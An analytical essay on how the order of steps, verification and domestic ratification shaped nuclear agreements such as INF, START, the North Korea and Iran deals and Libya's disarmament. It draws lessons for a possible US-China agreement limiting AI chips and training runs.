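The Soviet Union eliminated its last declared SS-20 on 11 May 1991, bringing the combined Soviet and US total to 2,692 eliminated missiles, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. INF inspections continued for ten more years because the ban was permanent and either side might have hidden missiles or built new ones.

New production was harder to verify. A factory at Votkinsk in Russia assembled the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked much like part of the banned SS-20. American monitors therefore watched the factory gates continuously, while Soviet monitors did the same at a plant in Magna, Utah. Each side could also make 20 short-notice visits a year to bases and support sites for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for the last five, for a total of 185. The United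 States carried out 851 INF inspections because it also made baseline counts and visits to watch missiles being destroyed.

START I inspections continued for eight years after the final limit took effect. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had a much weaker arrangement. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* says that it limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads but let each reduce at its own pace, using START I's inspections to monitor progress. The limit was due to take effect on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty would expire, but START I and its inspections ended three years earlier. If New START had not replaced the Moscow Treaty in 2011, the limit would have applied for one day, without inspections.

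### After the inspectors left

INF inspections ended on 31 May 2001. American officials later said that Russia had begun flight-testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the late 2000s. The United States raised the matter with Moscow in 2013, made the accusation public in 2014 and withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. Russia denied that the missile could fly 500 kilometres and accused the United States of installing missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles.

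Continuing the same inspections might not have caught the 9M729. They covered sites connected with the missiles of the 1980s, and inspectors had no general right to search elsewhere. Inspectors also could not have measured a missile's range by looking at it. Continued visits would at least have kept officials in regular contact, whereas the treaty's commission for compliance disputes did not meet between 2003 and 2016.

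New START's inspections stopped while the treaty was still in force. Both sides paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States then withheld its own data and notifications, but both governments said they still observed the numerical limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

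The loss of inspections mattered more for warheads than for missiles, because satellites could still be used to count missile silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads on each missile. The State Department concluded that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times during 2023, but it could not be sure.

Under START I, a country that dispersed its forces in a crisis could suspend inspections, but they had to resume four days after it announced that the dispersal had ended. New START has no such rule, and Russia gave no date for returning. A resumption rule would have made the breach clearer, but it probably wouldn't have brought the inspectors back. Panda and McKeon argue that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political, and the war in Ukraine was certainly one.

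Before New START expired, Vladimir Putin offered to keep its main limits for another year. Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US* reported that Trump never formally replied and wanted a better deal that included China. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington was still declining talks.

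### Missiles, chips and models

These timetables worked best for large objects that took a long time to build. AI chips share some of those qualities. Monitors could count the most advanced chips as they left the factory, much as inspectors counted missiles at Votkinsk. Inspectors could also record the chips in each declared data centre during a baseline inspection, as long as both governments stopped moving them during the count.

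Most of these procedures would not work for a trained model. START I inspectors could look inside a container only if it was almost as large as the missile part they were looking for, and a model fits on a few storage drives. START I also gave the host an hour to close off an inspection site, but a host could send a two-terabyte model to another city in under half an hour at 10 gigabits a second. The six-monthly data updates in the nuclear treaties would also be too infrequent, since a 100-day training run could start and finish between two of them.

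Destruction is also harder to verify for AI models than for missiles. INF inspectors watched workers cut cruise missiles in half lengthwise, but watching someone delete a model proves little if a copy exists elsewhere. INF's negotiators faced a similar problem with warheads, which are smaller and more secret than missiles. They let each side remove the nuclear device before destroying the missile, so the treaty eliminated 2,692 missiles without requiring anyone to dismantle a warhead. An AI agreement could similarly limit chips but not models. However, a stored model remains useful with far fewer chips than it took to train, while a warhead is much harder to deliver without a missile.

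The long phases also rested on the assumption that a missile would be about as dangerous in year seven as in year one. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given AI capability halves every year. After seven years, a fixed cap on training compute would permit a model that would have needed 128 times the cap at the start. Negotiators would have to halve the cap every year to hold capability steady, and cut it even faster to reduce capability.

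## What happened when one side gave up capabilities in stages for rewards?

Under their missile treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union each cut missiles in return for cuts by the other, so each could compare the other's cuts with its own. North Korea, Libya, Ukraine and Iran instead gave up nuclear capabilities, or promised to, in return for fuel, money, trade or security assurances. An AI agreement could take this form if China accepted limits on training in return for American chips or lower tariffs.

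The capabilities and rewards exchanged in these bargains have no common measure. For example, nobody can say how many tons of oil a closed reactor is worth. One side may also be able to take back what it gave much more easily than the other.

### Giving up a weapon for a reward that can end

Suppose a government destroys a weapons programme it values at 10 points in return for sanctions relief worth 3 points a year. The government breaks even only if the relief lasts at least three years and four months, which is most of an American presidential term. The other side can end the relief with a signature, and it has less reason to continue once the programme is gone because it already has what it wanted.

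The government could protect itself by storing its equipment instead of destroying it. If restoring the programme took 2 points, a sudden end to the relief would set the government back by those 2 points and some time. But the other side would have to worry about breakout.

Rewards also vary in how easily a government can take them back. It can reimpose a tariff in a day, but it can't recover oil that another country has burned. Sanctions that depend on many countries may be very hard to rebuild, especially at the United Nations, where any permanent member of the Security Council can veto them.

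| Bargain | Who performed first | What could be undone | Where performance stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North Korea, 1994 | North Korea, by about two months | The reactor freeze and future oil deliveries | Before the full accounting for plutonium, with the new reactors unfinished |
| North Korea, 2007 | Both, at about the same time | Most of the disablement work and future oil deliveries | At written terms for verification |
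| Libya, 2003–04 | Libya | American sanctions relief | Nuclear removal finished, chemical destruction did not |
| Ukraine, 1994 | Both, in matched shipments | Very little | Russia broke its security assurances in 2014 |
| Iran, 2015 | Iran, by up to three months | Sanctions relief and most limits on enrichment | The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 |
| Iran, 2026 | Both at once | Nearly everything | Within weeks, before any new nuclear step |

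### North Korea's reactor freeze

In 1994, North Korea had a small working reactor at Yongbyon and was building two larger ones. That October, it signed the *Agreed Framework* with the United States. North Korea had one month to freeze the reactors and the plant that extracted plutonium from reactor fuel. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, would monitor the freeze from the start. The United States had three months to begin delivering fuel oil. It also agreed to arrange two large power reactors, of a type less suited to making weapons material, by a target date of 2003.

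The negotiators postponed the hardest question, which was whether North Korea had accounted for all its plutonium. The CIA thought it had not, and that the missing amount was enough to make one or two weapons. Under the agreement, North Korea did not have to let inspectors investigate until a "significant portion" of the reactor project was complete, but it had to do so before the key nuclear parts arrived. An earlier IAEA demand for such an investigation had helped start the crisis in 1993, so insisting on it first might have prevented a freeze.

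The delay created a scheduling problem because the IAEA needed three to four years for the investigation, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. By 2002, American officials expected construction to reach the delivery of nuclear parts in 2005, the Congressional Research Service (2002) reported. If inspectors had started only then, the reactors would have sat unfinished until 2008 or 2009. The Bush administration therefore demanded that North Korea let inspections begin at once and threatened to suspend the project, although the Agreed Framework did not require inspections to start by then.

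The United States had trouble delivering its own part. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), Clinton promised to use the full powers of his office to arrange the reactors and the oil. The Congressional Research Service noted that Congress still had to approve money for the oil every year, and that the annual cost rose from about $30 million to more than $100 million. Builders did not pour concrete for the first reactor until August 2002.

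In October 2002, American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret uranium-enrichment programme, which offered a second route to a bomb. The consortium supplying the oil suspended deliveries from December and would resume them only if North Korea acted to end the programme, according to *KEDO Suspends Oil Shipments to North Korea* (Kerr, 2002). North Korea announced on 12 December that it would restart its frozen plants, expelled the inspectors on 31 December, and declared its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on 10 January 2003.

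North Korea's enrichment programme is good evidence of bad faith. The country had promised to take steps towards implementing a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment, and it had probably sought Pakistani help before Bush took office. But the change of government in Washington better explains why the whole agreement collapsed over the programme. When the Clinton administration suspected a secret underground site in 1998, it negotiated a visit, found empty tunnels and kept the freeze. John Bolton, a senior official under Bush, later called the enrichment intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework." By March 2003, the Congressional Research Service (2003) listed terminating the agreement first among the main elements of Bush's policy.

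The order of the steps probably made the agreement easier to abandon. After eight years, North Korea still had no electricity from the reactors and the United States had no account of the plutonium, so neither was close to receiving what it valued most. But the freeze held for those eight years. Thomas Hubbard, a former American ambassador to South Korea, concluded that without it North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003. Even if the true figure was only 20, stopping production was worth delaying an argument over one or two weapons.

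Nobody can tell from this case whether an earlier investigation would have saved the agreement, because North Korea never allowed one.

### "Action for action"

In September 2005, North Korea, the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea agreed to proceed by "commitment for commitment, action for action." North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon a year later, before it had taken any of the promised steps. Two agreements in 2007 then divided the work into phases.

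In the first phase, North Korea shut down its main plants at Yongbyon in July 2007 and received 50,000 tons of fuel oil. In the second, it had to declare all its nuclear activities and disable the plants by removing or damaging equipment, so that a restart would take months. In return, the other five countries in the talks would provide one million tons of oil or its equivalent, including the first shipment, and the United States would move towards taking North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism.

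The October 2007 agreement did not require the parties to settle how inspectors would check North Korea's declaration. North Korea delivered it in June 2008, about six months late. The United States then refused to take North Korea off its terrorism list without a verification protocol, according to the Arms Control Association's *Verification Dispute Stalls NK Nuclear Talks*. North Korea replied that verification belonged to the third phase. It stopped disabling its plants and began to reverse the work, as Kim recounts in *The Torturous Dilemma*.

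On 11 October 2008, Washington announced a verification agreement with North Korea and took the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The U.S. State Department (2008) said that North Korea had accepted scientific procedures, including sampling. Inspectors could use samples of soil, dust or equipment to work out what a plant had made without relying on its records. But according to American officials, North Korea had accepted sampling only verbally, and it soon said that it was bound only by the written terms. The last round of talks under Bush ended in December without a verification protocol.

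By then, the United States had little left to withhold. The Arms Control Association's *Six-Party Talks Stall Over Sampling* reported that North Korea had completed eight of the 11 disablement steps and received about 60 per cent of the fuel. Washington wanted to stop the deliveries, but it had just finished supplying its own 200,000 tons, and China and Russia said they would continue theirs. It had also granted its main political reward, and Klingner (2008) noted in *North Korea Nuclear Verification* that it did so before the terms of the verification agreement were public.

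Bad sequencing is a stronger explanation here than in 1994. The two sides had scheduled a declaration without agreeing how to check it, and each could point to a text or a conversation that supported its view. Still, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant in November 2010, which suggests that it had been developing the technology all along. Political changes may also have contributed, as Kim Jong Il reportedly had a stroke in August 2008 and new presidents took office in Seoul that year and in Washington the next. North Korea launched a long-range rocket in April 2009, expelled the inspectors again and tested a second weapon in May.

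If the other five governments in the six-party talks had demanded a written verification protocol in 2007, North Korea might have signed it, or the talks might have failed a year earlier. If the talks had failed, the five would have sent less fuel but lost a year in which Yongbyon was shut down.

### Libya's early removal

Libya gave up its nuclear programme much faster. Muammar Gaddafi's government announced its decision on 19 December 2003, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. In late January 2004, American aircraft flew out about 25 tonnes of equipment and documents, including designs for a weapon. A ship took most of the rest in March.

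The rewards came more slowly. The United States lifted its travel ban in February 2004 and most trade sanctions in April, and released frozen assets in September. It restored full diplomatic relations and took Libya off the terrorism list only in 2006. Libya had therefore made its irreversible concession before it received most of the rewards, which the United States could still reverse.

Libya had negotiated more carefully over money. In 2003, it agreed to pay up to $10 million to the family of each person killed in the 1988 bombing of an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. It put the money in escrow with a third party, which would release 40 per cent when the UN lifted its sanctions, 40 per cent when the United States lifted its own, and 20 per cent when the United States removed Libya from its terrorism list. The United States missed the deadline for the last condition, and the families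 received that money only in 2008, under a new settlement. The arrangement protected Libya from paying in full for sanctions relief that had not come, but it left the families waiting on American decisions they could not control.

The nuclear exchange succeeded partly because Libya had little to give up and badly wanted to end its isolation. It had bought centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, but was years from a bomb. Chemical disarmament under the fast schedule was incomplete. Libya had destroyed only about half of its declared mustard agent before the 2011 uprising, and the government that replaced Gaddafi that year declared chemical weapons he had hidden.

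Rebels overthrew and killed Gaddafi in 2011 with the help of NATO aircraft. In March of that year, North Korea's foreign ministry said the nuclear deal had been a trick to disarm Libya before attacking it. NATO intervened because of Gaddafi's assault on the uprising, not as a planned last step of the 2003 bargain. But a government considering disarmament may care more about what happened to Gaddafi than about why NATO intervened. A different order of steps would have made little difference unless Libya had continued its nuclear programme for years and built a working weapon.

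### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union dissolved, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads on its territory. In January 1994, the presidents of the United States, Russia and Ukraine agreed that, over ten months, Ukraine would send at least 200 warheads to Russia for dismantling and Russia would in return supply Ukrainian power stations with fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. Ukrainian experts could watch the dismantling. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to start making the fuel, so neither Russia nor Ukraine had to finance the first step alone.

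This part of the bargain worked, and the last warheads left Ukraine by June 1996. Both sides could count what arrived, and either could stop delivering if the other did.

Ukraine also wanted protection. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. The memorandum required them to consult but set no penalty for breaking the promise. Russia seized Crimea in 2014, almost 18 years after the last warhead had left, and Ukraine had no way to reverse its concession. Russia launched a full invasion in 2022.

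A better timetable could not have solved this problem, because a promise never to invade can never be completed. Ukraine could have asked for stronger guarantees, but the United States was unwilling to give them. The invasion also does not prove that keeping the warheads would have been safer. Russia controlled the codes needed to launch the missiles, and Ukraine would have had to pay for new controls and maintenance while under pressure from both Russia and the United States.

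### Iran, 2013–18

In an interim agreement of November 2013, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme for six months from January 2014. It would stop enriching uranium above 5 per cent, install no new centrifuges, and dilute or convert its stock of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, which was closer to weapons grade. In return, it would receive $4.2 billion of its frozen oil revenue in eight payments. Two of these payments, of $450 million each, depended on the IAEA confirming progress with the dilution. Most sanctions remained, so Iran still had a strong reason to negotiate, and the parties extended the arrangement twice.

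The 2015 Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) required more demanding steps. The parties concluded it on 14 July and adopted it on 18 October. Iran then removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, sent most of its enriched uranium abroad and filled the core of an unfinished reactor with concrete. Under the implementation annex, European sanctions would end "simultaneously with the IAEA-verified implementation" of these steps (European External Action Service). On 16 January 2016, the IAEA reported that Iran had complied, and the UN sanctions ended the same day (United Nations, 2016).

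The negotiators also dealt early with past weapons work, an issue that had caused much trouble in North Korea. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix A*, Iran had to give the IAEA the information it needed to complete its investigation before the agreement took effect. In December 2015, the agency concluded that Iran had run an organised weapons effort until 2003, with some activity continuing until 2009. Its board then ended the investigation. Critics thought this was too lenient, but the dispute no longer threatened the schedule.

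Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. American sanctions relief had lasted almost 28 months. In the earlier example, relief of that length would have been worth 7 points to a government that had given up 10. The relief was easy to end because much of it depended on waivers that the president had to renew every few months.

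A change of government best explains the withdrawal. Trump had campaigned against the agreement, and he objected to its expiry dates and its omission of missiles, not to the order in which the parties had acted in 2015 and 2016. Supporters of stricter terms can argue that permanent limits would have made the agreement harder to attack, but Trump might have withdrawn anyway.

Iran had kept its dismantled centrifuges in storage and its scientists at work, so it could resume nuclear work after the United States left the deal in 2018. It began exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019 and stopped applying extra inspection rules in February 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). Because Iran could reverse its concessions, it didn't lose everything when the United States left, but the rest of the world lost most of the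 agreement's benefits within a few years.

### How snapback worked

The UN sanctions were harder to restore than the American ones because Russia or China could have vetoed their return. The negotiators solved this by requiring a vote to keep the sanctions lifted instead of a vote to restore them. Under the resolution in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), any participant could notify the Council that another had seriously failed to meet its commitments. The old sanctions would then return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and so restore the sanctions.

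The process was automatic only after a participant had started it, and governments disagreed about who could. The United States tried in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal. It argued in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020) that the resolution named it as a participant, and that leaving a non-binding political arrangement had not changed its right to start the process. The remaining participants disagreed. The UN secretary-general said the uncertainty prevented him from proceeding, and the sanctions were not restored.

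France, Germany and Britain had a better claim and started the process on 28 August 2025. They had reason to act then because the mechanism would expire on 18 October and the process took 30 days. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its stock of highly enriched uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, the three countries said Iran had not seriously engaged with the offer, while Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iran had made workable proposals of its own.

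On 19 September, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, and the sanctions returned at midnight GMT on 27–28 September. China and Russia, both permanent members, joined Iran in rejecting the result, arguing that the three European governments had broken their own commitments and skipped the agreement's dispute procedure. Snapback formally restored the sanctions but could not force China and Russia to enforce them.

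Snapback also came six years after Iran began exceeding the limits, and after Israel and the United States had bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The size of the penalty may be one reason for the delay. The mechanism could not restore only some of the sanctions for a small violation, and Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat their return as grounds to stop complying. Schelling's point about drastic penalties applies here, since a government may tolerate many small violations to avoid ending the whole agreement.

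It also worked in only one direction. When the United States withdrew, Iran had no mechanism to restore its lost trade or penalize Washington, and could respond only by reducing its own compliance. The other participants tried to preserve the economic benefits, but Iran judged their efforts inadequate.

### The June 2026 memorandum

After the June 2025 attacks, Iran barred inspectors from the bombed sites. The IAEA had last located 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent there, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. On 27 February 2026, the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported that the agency could no longer say what the size or location of the stock was. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, starting a war.

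The United States and Iran reached a ceasefire in April and signed a memorandum in June. *Iran live updates* (Brennan, El-Bawab and Shalvey, 2026) published the text as American officials had read it out. The United States would start lifting its naval blockade of Iran at once and finish within 30 days, roughly in proportion to the recovery of shipping. It would also issue waivers for Iranian oil exports. Iran would use its "best efforts" to let commercial ships through the Strait of Hormuz without charge for 60 days. Talks on the final deal would begin only once the governments had started carrying out these measures.

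The governments left the hardest nuclear questions for the final deal, which they hoped to complete within 60 days. Iran promised to keep its nuclear programme as it was, but the memorandum did not require inspectors to return to the bombed sites before the final deal, so nobody outside Iran could check the state of the programme it had promised to preserve.

The agreement began to fail within three weeks. Iran read the shipping clause as recognising its right to manage the strait, while the United States thought it obliged Iran only to let ships pass safely. Iran fired on ships using a route it had not approved. The United States revoked the oil licence on 7 July, according to Geo News' *Why has the Iran-US ceasefire memorandum frayed?* (2026), and Iran later suspended its commitments. The text also said Iran's frozen funds would become fully available, but an American official told Turan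 that Washington would release them in phases tied to "verifiable milestones" (*US, Iran signed deal to end war, reopen Strait of Hormuz*, 2026).

This time, the same two governments signed the agreement and abandoned it, so a change of government can't explain the collapse. Bad faith is a possible explanation, since Gulf News' *Why the US–Iran deal collapsed* cited reports that Iranian hardliners treated the memorandum as a "tactical pause" and prepared for a larger war. But the hardliners reportedly feared that Washington and Israel were doing the same, so the preparations could also have come from mistrust. The vague wording would have caused trouble even between sincere governments. Almost everything the two sides exchanged was easy to reverse, so each risked little by entering the deal and had little to keep it from leaving.

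By late 2026, the two sides were again arguing over who should go first. Araghchi proposed that Washington meet its commitments one day and Iran reopen the strait and begin talks the next, the Bulgarian newspaper Standart reported. Washington had not publicly accepted. Iran's deputy foreign minister said on 15 November that the IAEA could not return to the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war was permanently over. He suspected that inspectors would help assess how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The United States and its European allies wanted access without further delay, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. The IAEA suggested gradual technical steps towards the inspectors' return, but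 on 1 December, The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) described the talks as still deadlocked.

### Which questions can wait

The uncertainty about North Korea's old plutonium was serious, but deferring the question in 1994 was fairly safe because inspectors could see that Yongbyon was producing no more. In 2026, deferring inspection was riskier because Iran might have been moving or enriching the missing uranium in the meantime.

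The parties to an AI agreement could probably postpone a full history of past training runs, because old models matter less as better ones appear. They would have more reason to settle at the start how to detect new runs, and to count chips before anyone could hide them. They should also write down how to check a declaration before anyone receives a reward for making one. If they leave this for a later phase, the side asking for checks may find, as Washington did in 2008, that the other side sees the request as a new demand.

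### Paying with chips

Some rewards are much easier to deliver in stages than others. North Korea could use each shipment of oil as it arrived, but a reactor produces no electricity until it is finished. Paying Iran in eight installments in 2014 had a similar advantage over one large transfer.

Suppose the United States agreed to sell China 100,000 advanced chips in return for a verified limit on training. If the United States delivered them all at once, China could keep them and ignore the limit. Suppose instead it delivered them in 12 monthly lots of about 8,300 chips. If China broke the limit just before one delivery and the United States found out just after the delivery two months later, China could receive three lots, or 25,000 chips, in that time. It would keep those chips, which would remain useful for years.

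Rented computing power would be easier to withdraw than chips, since an American company could cut off a Chinese customer the same day. China might value it less for that reason. A neutral country could hold some of the chips in escrow and release them to China as inspectors confirmed each stage. This would protect China if the United States later refused to send more. But both governments would need to trust that country to follow the rules under pressure, and the chips would lose value while in escrow.

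The side giving rewards also needs control over all of them. The United States could not stop the fuel going to North Korea in December 2008 because other governments were supplying it. If several countries sell chips to China, they would need to agree in advance on when to suspend deliveries.

### When penalties should be automatic

An automatic penalty is harder for a government to drop under political pressure or to save the deal, but it can punish an honest mistake. A discretionary penalty lets officials consider the circumstances, but they may delay it for years or, as Trump did in 2018, end sanctions relief when inspectors have found no violation.

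The parties could make small penalties automatic and leave large ones to negotiation. For example, a missed inspection could suspend the next shipment of chips, while ending all sales would require a formal decision. Access is a useful trigger because the two sides can usually agree on whether inspectors entered a building, even when they disagree about what happened inside. The rule would have to apply to both sides, so if the United States missed a delivery, China could suspend the corresponding part of its limit.

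Iran's case shows why even a simple rule needs exceptions. Everyone agrees that inspectors have not entered the bombed sites since June 2025, but Iran blames the attacks, and the other side includes the governments that carried them out. Negotiators would have to decide beforehand whether an attack on a declared site, or a credible threat of one, excuses the site's owner from admitting inspectors.

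## How does the order of steps affect approval at home?

Congress had to approve the money for North Korea's fuel oil every year, and American sanctions relief for Iran ended under a president who had campaigned against the deal. In both cases, American negotiators had promised a foreign government something they couldn't guarantee at home. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) calls this kind of bargaining a two-level game, in which a negotiator has to satisfy both a rival abroad and the people at home who can block the result. These may be senators who vote on a treaty, or generals and ministers who can quietly fail to carry it out.

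Putnam calls the set of deals that would win approval at home a win-set. Two governments can agree only on a deal that is in both their win-sets, and timing can determine whether one exists. Suppose US senators will accept a cap on AI training only if inspections in China start within three months of the cap, while China's security agencies won't admit inspectors before the second month. The negotiators can choose any date in the second or third month. If a few senators then insist on inspections within one month, no date satisfies both sides, however much the two presidents want a deal.

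A small win-set, meaning a narrow range of agreements that could win approval at home, can be useful in negotiations. An American negotiator who can truthfully say that the Senate would reject an offer may get a better one. But if the negotiator misjudges what the Senate will approve, the country may fail to do what it promised, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. The other government may find this hard to distinguish from cheating.

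### The cost of moving first

Mattes and Weeks (2018) measured how Americans react when a president makes the first concession. In April and May 2017, they surveyed a representative sample of 1,200 US citizens about a fictional president in a tense dispute with China over the Arctic in 2027. They described the president as either a hawk or a dove, chosen at random. The president withdrew troops and cancelled military exercises in half the cases, and changed nothing in the other half.

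The withdrawal raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove but only 12 for a hawk. The researchers then told people how China had responded. If China took advantage, people punished both kinds of president, and doves more severely. If China responded in a friendly way, people supported the hawk more but still penalized the dove. The full article, *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019), reports a series of such experiments and concludes that hawks are better placed to start a reconciliation. Voters seem to assume that a hawk would make a concession only if it served the country.

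The dove's penalty after a friendly response suggests that a later success may not repair the damage from an early concession. A dovish president would do better to announce a gain before the concession or on the same day. However, the experiment tested only a withdrawal that China had not yet matched, so it doesn't show how voters would react to a simultaneous exchange or to a concession that began only after inspectors arrived.

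Leaders seem to be aware of the risk. Goldfien (2025), in *To Agree or Not to Agree*, cites research suggesting that dovish leaders may approach rivals when comfortably ahead in the polls. *The domestic consequences of international over-cooperation* uses a survey experiment to study how the public reacts to offers that fail to change a rival's behaviour, and suggests that this reaction helps explain why leaders prefer tougher policies.

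### What a Senate vote costs

A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, most of whom know less than the president about whether the other side will comply. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) uses a mathematical model and four nuclear agreements to study how presidents overcome this problem.

Suppose senators think there is a 50 per cent chance that China would honour an AI limit, and will ratify only if they think the chance is at least two-thirds. If the president would sign only after seeing reassuring intelligence, signing raises their estimate. But a president who wants to slow AI down whatever China does would sign either way, so the signature leaves their estimate at 50 per cent. Kreps and colleagues argue that a dovish president can persuade them with an endorsement from a hawkish senator who has seen the same intelligence. That senator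 can ask for something in return, usually more military spending in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Colleagues can still learn from an endorsement they know was given in return for concessions, because the senator would have demanded more to support an unsafe treaty.

Jimmy Carter nearly managed this with SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons that he signed in June 1979. Senator Sam Nunn wanted military spending to grow by at least 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and Carter had asked for 3. While they bargained, news broke of a Soviet brigade in Cuba, and Iranian militants took American diplomats hostage. Carter offered about 4 per cent on 12 December. Later that month, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and he gave up on the vote. Kreps and colleagues quote the political scientist Dan Caldwell's judgement that the Senate would have ratified the treaty in mid to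 late August. Nobody can test this, but the delay exposed the treaty to events that had little to do with its terms.

Barack Obama also promised more money as time passed. He offered $80 billion to modernise nuclear weapons when he sent New START to the Senate in May 2010, and raised this to about $85 billion over ten years after the Republicans made large gains in that year's elections. The Senate then approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26. Republican presidents had an easier time. The Senate approved both parts of Richard Nixon's SALT I by 88 votes to 2, and most of the weapons spending he promised was for programmes he already wanted.

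Comparing two pairs of treaties can't isolate the effect of the president's reputation. Relations with Moscow deteriorated while the Senate was considering SALT II, and Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia had raised doubts about New START before the Senate voted on it. Kreps and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to tell a senator who distrusts a treaty from one who wants to deny the president a victory.

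In return for approving an AI treaty, senators might ask for more military computing power. Moscow doesn't seem to have objected to the spending that accompanied SALT II and New START, but Beijing might object to extra chips because they could also train models above the treaty's limit. Senators can also ask for more after the president has signed, when reopening the terms with China is much harder. Bringing a few of the most sceptical senators into the talks early would be sensible, although they could still ask for more later.

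### How much verification is enough?

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 had no inspections of its own and relied on those of START I. Senator John Kerry thought it exceptionally flimsy. The Senate voted 50 to 45 against a proposal to strengthen the treaty's verification, then approved it unanimously. In 2010, New START included its own detailed inspections, and 26 senators voted against it. The inspections gave senators more to examine and criticise, but Republicans also trusted President Obama less than they had trusted President Bush.

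The political scientist Nancy Gallagher, in her 1999 history *The Politics of Verification*, treats verification standards as political choices. Supporters and opponents of arms control can both say they want good verification while disagreeing about how much is enough. In the 1970s, American officials asked for "adequate" verification, meaning they could detect any significant violation in time to respond. The Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification, which sounded stricter, but Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze defined it for senators in 1988 in much the same way.

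Opponents can also ask for protection against a new way of cheating. In 1959, the physicist Albert Latter calculated that a nuclear explosion in a huge underground cavity might produce a seismic signal about 300 times weaker than usual. In a small American test in a Mississippi salt dome in 1966, the signal was about 70 times weaker. Critics of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty were still arguing in 1999 that a country might hide tests this way, although instruments had improved greatly by then. The Senate rejected the treaty that October by 51 votes to 48. Bower (2008) writes that this was widely considered the worst foreign policy defeat of Bill Clinton's presidency.

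Latter's objection was based on real physics, and some objections to an AI treaty would be equally sound. For example, distillation can get around a compute limit, and so can splitting a training run across small sites. But a senator can always ask for one more loophole to be closed. If Daley is right that better monitoring makes states more guarded, waiting for a perfect system could also reduce the access that states offer.

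A president could make the verification standard harder to change by publishing it before negotiations begin. The standard might, for example, require a 90 per cent chance of detecting a run of 10^26 operations within 30 days. Senators could still vote against the treaty, but they would have to argue that the standard was wrong from the start or that the treaty failed to meet it.

### Do citizens punish broken promises?

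An audience cost is the domestic political damage a leader suffers for breaking a public commitment or backing down from a threat. If leaders expect this damage, their public promises become more believable, because cheating would lose them support at home as well as the other side's cooperation.

*Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) used survey experiments to test whether people disapprove more of a leader who makes a threat and doesn't carry it out. In the main experiment, about 1,100 American adults read about a country that had sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some read that the US president stayed out, and others that he threatened to intervene and then didn't. Disapproval was about 16 percentage points higher in the second group, although the outcome was the same. The gap was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

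A promise to obey an AI limit is closer to a promise of restraint than to a threat. In experiments, Americans have also disapproved of fictional presidents who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it, so leaders who break an AI limit may lose approval too. But these experiments describe a single event that everyone can see. A government that secretly broke a training limit would lose no approval at home until someone exposed it.

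Historians and political scientists have questioned how much audience costs matter outside surveys. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard argued in 2011 that leaders usually avoid clear threats so that they can change course, and that citizens care more about the policy than about consistency. The historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers and found little sign that audience costs had affected the outcomes. The surveys are good evidence that people dislike broken commitments, but weaker evidence that this dislike affects what leaders do.

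In a 2019 article, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe tested the idea in China with two survey experiments about territorial disputes. Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction when their government had explicitly threatened to use force. But they approved of vague tough talk, even when no action followed. They also approved more of restraint when the government said that it would lead to success later. Chinese leaders may therefore lose approval if they break a clear promise, but they also have ways to explain a concession. However, a rule about data centres is likely to arouse much weaker national feeling than a territorial dispute.

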